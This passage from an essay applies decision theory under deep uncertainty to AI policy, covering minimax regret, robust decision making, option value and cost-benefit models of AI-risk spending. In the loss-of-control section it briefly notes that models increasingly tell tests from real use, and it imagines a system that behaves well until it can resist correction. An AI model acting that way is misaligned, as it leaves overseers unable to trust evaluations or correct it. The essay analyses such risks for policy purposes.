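- **MaxMinEU** scores each option by the lowest expected utility that any member gives it. Investment wins with about 82, against 65 for no spending and 40 for the halt.
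- **HurwiczEU** takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. Investment wins unless the government puts more than about 93% of the weight on the highest.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that all of these rules give one or two members too much power. Under Liberal, a single member can make an option permissible against the advice of everyone else. Under MaxMinEU, the government switches to the halt if one member who believes *p* is 95% joins the committee, even though everyone else still prefers investment or no spending. Under HurwiczEU, only the most optimistic and most pessimistic members count.

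Even so, the range is useful because it shows whether a disagreement about probabilities affects the decision and how large the loss from a mistake would be. In this example, investing when *p* is really 1% loses about 1.2 points, and failing to invest when it is 25% loses about 17.

### Maximin

A government that follows maximin looks only at the worst payoff of each option. These are −100, 0 and 40, so it halts.

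This guarantees 40 without anyone having to defend a probability. An insurer can accept a gamble with good average results because it makes thousands of them and the losses even out. Humanity can't offset extinction with later gains, so good average results are less reassuring when extinction is possible.

But maximin compares options only by their worst cases. Suppose better protection raised investment's payoff in the severe early state from 0 to 39. Compared with the halt, investment would then be 58 points better if disruption is mild, 30 points better if severe harm comes late, and 1 point worse if it comes early. A government using maximin would still halt, even if it thought the chance of early severe harm was one in a million. Gardiner's conditions rule out maximin in such a case, partly because the government would give up gains that people care about.

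### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule also needs no probabilities, but it accounts for the losses from excessive caution. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. If disruption is mild, for example, the best payoff is 100 and the halt's payoff is 40, so the halt's regret is 60.

| | Mild disruption | Severe and late | Severe and early | Largest regret |
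|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | 50 | 140 | 140 |
| Investment in protection | 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

A government that minimises its largest regret invests, because investing never leaves it more than 40 points below the best it could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an action's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice across states. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, interprets worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. On that interpretation, a government that halted and then learned that AI would have been harmless would owe its citizens 60 points.

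Climate researchers use the rule when their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates each policy's regret in 100 states of the world and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It also tests choosing the policy with the lowest average regret. This puts less emphasis on the worst case, but a plain average gives every state the same weight, much as if all were equally probable.

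The best-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose an adviser proposes putting the whole economy on an emergency footing, with payoffs of 10, 10 and 70. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But the proposal raises the best payoff in the severe early state from 40 to 70, which raises investment's largest regret to 70. The halt's largest regret is still 60, so the government switches from investment to the halt, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

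### What happens if protection works badly

The case for investment also depends on how well the protection works. Suppose it does little against early harm, so that its last payoff is −60 instead of 0. Its largest regret then rises from 40 to 100, and a government using minimax regret halts instead. The choice changes at a payoff of −20, so protection has to improve the severe early outcome by at least 80 points over doing nothing for this rule to favour it.

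Expected utility is less sensitive to the change. With the payoff at −60, investment is still the best option for any *p* between about 4% and 62%. A government that is confident that *p* is in this range can keep investing in fairly weak protection, whereas one that uses minimax regret needs evidence that the protection works.

The halt's payoff of 40 is an assumption too. If a rival country built the dangerous system anyway, the halt's payoff in the severe early state might be −80. Investment would then be the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret, even with its own payoff at −60. Decision rules take the payoffs as given, so supporters of investment and supporters of a halt both have to show that their measure would work.

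### Choosing what is good enough

*Satisficing* means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of plausible futures. One reason to use it is that a plan tuned to one forecast can fail badly if the forecast is wrong. Another is that people who disagree about what will happen may still agree on which outcomes they could accept.

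The result depends heavily on what counts as good enough. If the government requires at least 50 points, investment passes in two states, spending nothing passes in one and the halt passes in none, so the government invests. If it requires only 30, the halt passes in all three states and investment in two, so it halts. The lower standard leads to the more drastic measure here because the halt scores at least 30 but less than 50 in every state.

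Robust satisficing can also permit a plainly inferior choice. Suppose a badly run investment programme pays 60, 55 and −50. It is worse than the original in every state, but with a threshold of 50 it passes in the same two states, so the rule ranks the two equally. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition. The government would first find the options that pass in the most states, then choose among them on other grounds, such as rejecting any option that is worse than another in every state.

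### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions involve far more than three possible futures. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, uses computers to examine hundreds or thousands of them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out its principles. Lempert's more recent advice on deep uncertainty is similar.

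Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward", because it starts with a plan instead of a forecast. It has four steps:

1. The people involved define their goals, their options, what they are uncertain about and how they will measure success.
2. Analysts run a computer model many times with different assumptions. Each run shows how a plan performs in one plausible future.
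3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. The decision-makers consider changes that would make the plan less vulnerable, and whether they are worth the cost. The group then tests the revised plan in the same way.

The revised plan is often adaptive, meaning that it specifies what to do now, what to monitor, and what to change if conditions change in a particular way. In the 2003 book's method, the computer also searches for futures in which a favoured strategy would fail. If it finds none, the case for the strategy is stronger.

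RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water to meet growing demand, and it left out climate change. In 2007 RAND's analysts began testing the plan against different assumptions about climate, the cost of imported water, water-saving technology and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

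The plan failed in about 120 of 200 cases. The analysts considered six uncertain factors and found that costs were high when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it that reached the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan should do reasonably well.

They then tested a version in which the agency kept the same early projects but compared projected supply with demand every five years and acted if the gap grew too large. That alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, and this plan failed in 25 cases. Adopting every improvement on the list at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

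Most of the gain came from a commitment to check and respond, which costs little at the start. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis also helped build agreement among ratepayers, including some who doubted climate change. But the falls from 120 to 30 and 25 come from a computer model. They show that the plan became less sensitive to the assumptions RAND tested, and only experience can show whether it produced cheaper or more reliable water.

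### Do the scenarios bring probabilities back in?

If a plan fails in 120 of 200 cases, users of robust decision making (RDM) are not supposed to conclude that it has a 60% chance of failure, since they adopted the method because they did not trust the probabilities. But if the number of failures doesn't indicate how likely failure is, it is unclear why anyone should prefer a plan that fails in fewer cases.

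The worked example has the same problem. Suppose an option passes in a given state if it comes within 30 points of the best option available there. Investment passes in the mild state and the severe late state, and the halt passes in the two severe states, so they tie. Now an analyst divides the severe early state into early harm from a cyberattack and early harm from loss of control, with the same payoffs as before. The halt now passes in three of the four states and investment in two, so the government halts. If the analyst had divided the mild state instead, the government would have invested. Splitting a state counts it twice, which has the same effect as doubling its probability relative to the others.

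Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to avoid when analysts count futures. Exactly one of the futures will happen, so scoring a plan by the share of futures in which it succeeds looks very much like treating all the futures as equally likely. Advocates of RDM rejected precise probabilities, yet they appear to have adopted uniform ones without arguing for them.

Another version of RDM may escape the objection. Analysts can test a plan against many probability distributions instead of many futures, and count the distributions under which its expected result is acceptable. But this count seems to require a probability for each distribution, and Savage showed that such probabilities combine the distributions into a single one. For example, a government that gives equal weight to the views that *p* is 1% and that it is 25% has in effect adopted a *p* of 13%.

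Mogensen and Thorstad reply on RDM's behalf that perhaps no single distribution is correct, and the evidence supports only the range as a whole. In that case the weights are not probabilities of being correct, and Savage's argument does not apply. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and they point out that it fits badly with the way RDM's advocates often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that there is a right answer.

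They also compare robust satisficing with voting. An older rule, the *domain criterion*, chooses the option that is best under the largest share of the probability distributions. This works like an election in which each voter names one candidate, so similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. The mix wins, but if the ballot contains two slightly different mixes, each may get 30%, and the tax wins. Robust satisficing is more like an election in which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable, so supporters of one mix can also approve the other. This is an advantage for a government choosing a protection budget, because it could divide the money between research and security in countless ways.

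The advantage holds only if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed when someone adds an option. RDM usually measures acceptability by regret, which can change with the list of options, as the emergency-footing proposal showed. Lempert and colleagues defended regret in their 2003 book, arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no choice could have prevented it, every option would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

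They tentatively conclude that the rule is worth refining. But they note that some rivals to approval voting need no threshold, so a good argument against the domain criterion is not by itself an argument for satisficing. The methods are also too new to have a record of success in long-term policy that supporters could rely on.

RDM is easier to defend when analysts use it to find which assumptions matter, and don't judge a policy simply by how many of the tested cases it fails in. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the result depended mainly on two, the likelihood of a very large attack and how much Congress would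 pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

Members of Congress still had to judge whether they would really refuse to help the uninsured, but they didn't need a precise forecast to do so. The 2.6% threshold in the worked example is useful in the same way. The choice of cases still matters, since analysts cannot discover a weakness in a future they left out. In a forum discussion, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of these methods accepts that the charge of arbitrariness is justified, but answers that analysts can select scenarios systematically, though this still requires judgement about what is plausible.

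### Applications to AI policy

There is little sign that anyone has carried out a full RDM analysis of AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, recommends that think tanks test their policies on tens of thousands of computer-generated scenarios, and its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, for example, where most of the best AI chips are made, the right recommendation would depend on whether the factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Even a few such factors produce more combinations than people can work through by hand. The author also warns that if the method caught on, think tanks that shared a model would tend to make the same mistakes.

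A bigger obstacle is the lack of a suitable model. RAND's analysts could build on existing software for simulating water systems, but nobody has a comparable model linking a safety budget to the chance of losing control of an AI system. Running a poor model 10,000 times would not make its results reliable. Analysts could vary the model's structure as well as its inputs, but for now the results would mostly reflect their assumptions about how well protection works. RDM is probably more useful for narrower problems, such as chip supply or the response to a cyberattack, where more of the causal links are understood.

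So far, people have mostly tested AI policy through exercises. Girven reports that a RAND team ran 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, each based on one of nine crisis scenarios involving AGI. The scenarios included economic disruption, cyberattacks and rogue AI agents. The team wanted to find out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government would need. Such sessions can reveal that officials hesitate or lack a plan, which a computer model could easily leave out. But nine scenarios cover very little of what could happen, so a policy that works in all of them may still fail in others.

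*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses RDM's reasoning without its computations. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still share their plans for responding to it, so he proposes that a public authority keep a registry of these plans and check them for gaps. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even though they wanted to avoid it. If AI companies behave similarly, deep uncertainty will reduce spending on protection just when the case for a robust strategy is strongest.

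*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty. It recommends that policymakers be able to act early, expand their measures if necessary, and adjust them quickly as conditions change. This approach resembles the adaptive version of the water plan, although a regulator may find it harder to change its plans than a utility that controls its own projects.

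Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to national security. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and should keep as many long-term options open as possible. They propose neither winning the race to advanced AI nor restricting its pace. The worked example cannot show the value of keeping options open, because its government chooses once and cannot revise its decision after learning more.

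## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

Governments can often wait, learn more, and then reconsider. Economists call the extra value of keeping later choices open *option value*. It can justify delaying a technology even when deploying it immediately looks worthwhile on average. But similar reasoning can also favour deploying sooner, depending on how people learn about the danger and whether they can undo a deployment that goes wrong.

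### Where option value comes from

The idea grew out of decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Old forests are hard to restore, and their exact worth to later generations is unknown. Analysts often replaced that unknown worth with its average and weighed it against the benefits of building. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, even for planners who care only about average results.

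Suppose a planner has to choose between clearing a forest and keeping it. If she clears it today, later discoveries about the forest can't help her. If she waits, she can keep the forest if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and clear it if it doesn't. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the gain in a form that amounts to this:

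option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

Here *keep* and *clear* are the later benefits of each choice, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for a planner who learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result for a planner who has to choose using only the averages. The first term can't be smaller, because an informed planner can always make the choice she would have made without the information, and it is larger only if something she might learn would change that choice.

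Waiting has no option value if we learn nothing from it, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, stresses. The irreversibility effect is easiest to prove for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

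### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that deploying it causes a single irreversible loss of 80. If a government deploys it now, the expected net benefit is 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 4, so deployment passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the government instead waits one period and learns whether the technology would cause the loss, it gives up the first period's yield but can deploy the technology only if it is safe. The expected net benefit is then 0.8 × 10 = 8.

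Fisher's formula gives an option value of 8, because a government that waited and learned nothing would do best not to deploy. Compared with deploying now, however, waiting to learn gains only 4. The OECD cites later work by Traeger showing that the environmental economists' measure and the one used for business investments are related but distinct, although Fisher had thought them equivalent. The smaller figure is more useful for a budget because it is the most the government should pay for the chance to wait and learn.

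Waiting is better than deploying now if the probability of harm is above one in seven, or about 14%. Deploying now still has a positive expected value if the probability is below 25%, so between 14% and 25% the government should postpone a deployment that would pass the ordinary expected-value test. Below 14% the government should deploy at once, although the possible harm is just as irreversible.

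Now suppose that harm appears early and that withdrawing the technology limits the loss to 40. If the government deploys now, a safe technology still yields 20, while a dangerous one yields 10 in the first period and then causes a loss of 40. Deploying now therefore yields an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 40) = 10, more than the 8 from waiting.

Waiting is also the worse choice if the government can learn only by deploying. After waiting a period, it would know no more than before, and deploying then would have an expected value of 10 − 16 = −6. Never deploying would be better, so waiting is worth 0, compared with 4 for deploying now.

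A trial on a small scale is another possibility. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, finds that a pilot can beat both immediate deployment and passive waiting if it teaches the firm enough for its cost. Suppose that only deployment teaches, and that the government starts at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the yield and a tenth of the possible loss:

- If the trial always reveals the truth, it is worth about 7.4, because the government can expand a safe technology and stop a dangerous one.
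- If the trial reveals a danger only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the probability of harm from 20% to just 18%. That is too little to justify expanding, and the trial is worth about 0.4.
- If even a small trial can cause the full loss of 80, it is worth −7, which is worse than doing nothing.

Few studies have estimated option value in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

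The Iowa result is an argument for delaying environmental protection, since money spent on a clean-up is hard to recover. People have made the same argument about climate policy, and the OECD replies that warming may be irreversible too. Money spent on AI safety is also hard to recover, but that loss is limited, and the harm the spending is meant to prevent may not be limited.

### If time alone reveals the danger

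Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has some probability of eventually causing a disaster. If it does, each sector using it has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, and the sectors that can't switch suffer damage in proportion to the new technology's capability.

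Every year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. In the earlier working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) derive a rule for when a sector should switch. In simplified notation, it should switch once

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *G* is this year's gain from using the new technology, *μ* is the current probability that it is the dangerous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *η* is the chance of being stuck, and *L* is the present value of what a stuck sector loses. At first *μ* is high and *G* is small, so no sector switches. As years pass without trouble, the sectors with the least potential for damage go first and the riskier ones follow. Adoption usually starts slowly and then accelerates.

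Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster. The figure is twice the median that AI experts gave for existential risk in a 2022 survey, because it also covers lesser harms. The example assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

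When a technology improves faster, only the more dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt it. One reason is that damage grows with capability, so a technology that improves quickly does more harm if it goes wrong. The other is that when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of the total. With these numbers, the safest sectors would switch under the rule after about 9 years if growth is fast and about 18 if it is slow.

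The paradox depends on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's capability. In the paper's *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that damage stays the same however capable the technology becomes, and find that faster growth then leads to faster adoption. They defend the original assumption by arguing that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capability. This is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less obvious for harms from relying on an inadequate system, which might shrink as the system improves.

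Unregulated firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date can do better than no regulation.

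They assume that the disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so holding back does not slow learning. They made this assumption mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or raise the risk. They also leave out choices about how people use the technology, and say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

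### If people have to use AI to learn about it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that use is the only source of evidence. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Full adoption is therefore certain to reveal whether AI is harmful, while nothing is learned if no one adopts it.

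Suppose AI yields 10 per period at full adoption and, if it is harmful, does 40 of damage in every period of use. A government that could learn nothing would adopt AI fully if the probability of harm were below 25% and not at all if it were higher. If the government can learn from use and withdraw AI if it proves harmful, Gans's payoff formula, without discounting, supports full adoption up to a probability of 40%. At 35%, the government expects to lose 4 in the first period, but it has a 65% chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining 10 in the second, an expected gain of 6.5.

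If adoption is permanent, the chance to learn can make an optimistic government more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one bolder. At a 20% probability of harm, a government that could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere. If it can learn, it does best to adopt AI in two-thirds of the economy and hold back the rest until it has seen the results. At 27%, it would adopt AI nowhere without learning, but with learning it does best to adopt AI in about 45% of the economy, because the evidence is worth the risk.

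Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover the harm with a fixed probability whether or not anyone uses AI. In that case, if adoption is permanent, an optimistic government should delay, much as Acemoglu and Lensman conclude. The two papers share the same logic but differ on where evidence comes from.

But the society in Gans's model always survives the first period and can act on what it has learned. He focuses mainly on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophic risk more with artificial general intelligence than with current systems. He also assumes that full adoption reveals the truth within one period. If a harm takes ten years to appear, or nobody can trace it to AI, wide use may entrench AI well before anyone has evidence of the harm.

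### If both teach something

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, through development or deployment, and can never scale it back. Scaling up and waiting both produce evidence, and some side effects appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is too eager to scale up because it captures more of the gains than society does or bears less of the harm.

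The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how eager it is to scale the technology, and wants the rule that gives the best result in the worst of these cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* is such a rule. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the choice were its own, given its evidence, and makes that the cap. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator can raise the cap faster if the evidence is reassuring, and may stop raising it if the evidence is bad.

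The basic argument of the proof is that if the firm knew no more than the regulator, no rule could do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan delivers. The speed limit guarantees that much, because a firm that is more eager than society will stay below the limit only if it has learned something bad or thinks it might soon, and in that case society benefits from its caution too.

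They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that provides the guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace. Under other rules, a firm that expects the regulator to give way can scale up or hold back to influence the next version of the rule.

The guarantee covers the firm's private information and preferences, but the height of the cap still depends on the probability the regulator initially assigns to the technology being dangerous. Regulators who started at 1% and at 25% could set very different caps, and the theorem would support both. The model also has only one firm, so it can't show what happens when a rival abroad ignores the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

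In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That learning is a real benefit of continuing, but the lack of significant harm is weak evidence that the letter was premature, since a gamble with a 20% chance of disaster still turns out well 80% of the time.

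### Which AI harms fit which assumptions

No single model fits all of AI. The classification below is a judgement about some typical harms.

| Harm | Can tests reveal it before wide use? | Can one undo the deployment? | Likely best approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Partly | Yes if the developer runs the model, no if its weights are public | Test first, especially before publishing weights |
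| Fraud and disinformation | Partly, but criminals find new uses | Mostly, though victims' losses remain | Deploy, watch and correct |
| Damage to learning in schools | Hardly, because pupils and teachers adapt | With difficulty | Trial in some schools |
| Loss of control | Unreliably | Perhaps not at all | Research and testing before each increase in capability |

Tests work well when a product behaves in use as it did in the laboratory, as in Gans's examples of drugs and building codes, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. AI might discourage pupils by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them personal teaching, and a short experiment can't show which effect will be larger after some years.

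Acemoglu and Lensman argue that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it is clear that they harm learning. If they are right, and Gans is right that evidence of harm comes from using AI, then schools can learn about the harm only by adopting AI, and that adoption can't be reversed. Gans's results for that case favour adopting AI in part of the system first.

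Whether a developer can withdraw an AI model depends on how it was released. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch off access. Once it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot recall them all. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger before publishing weights than before opening a paid service.

Loss of control is the hardest case because every source of evidence about it has problems. Waiting yields little evidence unless somebody is doing research in the meantime. Evidence from real use may come too late, since a serious enough failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less informative than they used to be.

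A speed limit would help if weaker systems failed first in smaller ways, so people saw the trouble while they could still contain it. It would help much less if a system behaved well until it was capable enough to resist correction. Each cautious step would then be like the trial that reveals a danger only one time in ten, and a long run of good results would give false confidence.

### What this means for research spending

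Research that reveals danger without deployment lets a government learn about a harm without exposing people to it. In the version of the worked example where the government can learn only by deploying, the best choice is to deploy now, which is worth 4. If researchers could determine in one period whether the technology is safe, waiting would be worth 8, so the government should be willing to pay up to the difference, 4, for their work. If they needed only half a period, a safe technology would still yield 15, so the expected value of waiting would be 0.8 × 15 = 12 and the research would be worth up to 8.

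Waiting for tests can be worthwhile even if they miss some dangers. If the tests never raise a false alarm and take a full period, waiting for them beats deploying now only if they catch more than about 71% of dangers. If they take half a period, the threshold falls to about 38%. Money for faster testing can therefore be as useful as money for more accurate testing. Gans suggests improving the precision of lab learning because it could be the cheapest way to learn.

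Preparedness partly substitutes for this research. An emergency system that made early withdrawal possible, as in the earlier variation, would raise the value of deploying now from 4 to 10. The half-period research would then add 2 instead of 8. Gans similarly concludes that a government that invests more in limiting harm has less need to learn about it in advance. But this substitution works only for harms that an emergency system can limit, which may not include loss of control.

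The research can be worth these sums only if its findings can change the decision. If developers will deploy the system regardless of the test results, those results may help them repair it but can't prevent a dangerous deployment. A government that pays for testing also needs some way to make developers wait for the results. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that the government should put off the research in the hope of better tools only if the extra protection later outweighs the hazard in the meantime.

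The value of the research still depends on the probability of danger. In the example, if the technology was dangerous, a perfect, instant test would let the government avoid a loss of 80 by giving up a yield of 20, a net gain of 60. The test is therefore worth 0.6 to someone who puts the chance of danger at 1%, and 15 to someone who puts it at 25%.

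## How much spending cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. This sum is called the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use a figure of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Several authors have used the same method to ask how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

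Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he notes that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response, though he doubts that 4% was the right amount.

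But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much of the risk money can remove, and Jones built a model that accounts for this.

### The model

People have an income *y*. They spend *x* of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest, *c*. After a period of *T* years, ten in the main version, there is a single chance *δ*(*x*) that AI kills everyone. People choose *x* to maximise

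*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the welfare they get from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and *β* discounts the future. They care only about themselves. The model takes the development of AI as given, unlike an earlier paper in which Jones asked how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth.

The best *x* satisfies the first-order condition

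*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

This means people should keep spending until the safety they gain from the last dollar is worth only as much to them as the consumption they give up. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed, who discussed the paper at a conference, says in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the last dollar per person has to lower the risk by one in ten million if a life is worth $10 million.

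Jones rearranges the condition to get the share of income, *s*, that people should spend:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk to about 0.993%. The *risk* is 1%. The *value of life* is $10 million divided by a year's consumption per person of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives a rough lower bound:

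0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

To get more exact results, Jones has to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. He assumes that only some of the risk is avoidable and that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%.

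| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
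| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation of equal size | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget can shrink when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk instead of 50%, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The 8.1% average is not itself a recommended budget, because each run calculates the best budget for a government that knows the true values, and no government does.

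These numbers did not change between the January 2025 draft and the March revision, but Jones's wording became more careful. He wrote in January that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal" and in March that it "could be optimal". The abstract of his published chapter keeps the main conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, but extends the period of danger from the next decade to "the next decade or two". In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he still gave an average of slightly more than 8%, with zero in about a third of runs.

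### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At that value of life, the reduction is worth only about $33,000, and even removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth $50,000.

The source of the problem appears to be the way the model handles the length of the period. It is easiest to see in Jones's condition for spending nothing. In simplified form, the best budget is zero if

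*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all of the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. Jones puts WTP at 0.6 after adjusting for the years people will already have lived by the time the danger comes. The baseline is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile in the model. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

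The formula includes *T* because ten years of spending achieve about ten times as much as one year. But they also cost ten times as much, and the formula leaves that out. If it included the full cost, *T* would cancel and the baseline would be 0.3. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the danger, and removing all of it is worth 60% of a year's GDP, so the benefit would be about 30% of the cost.

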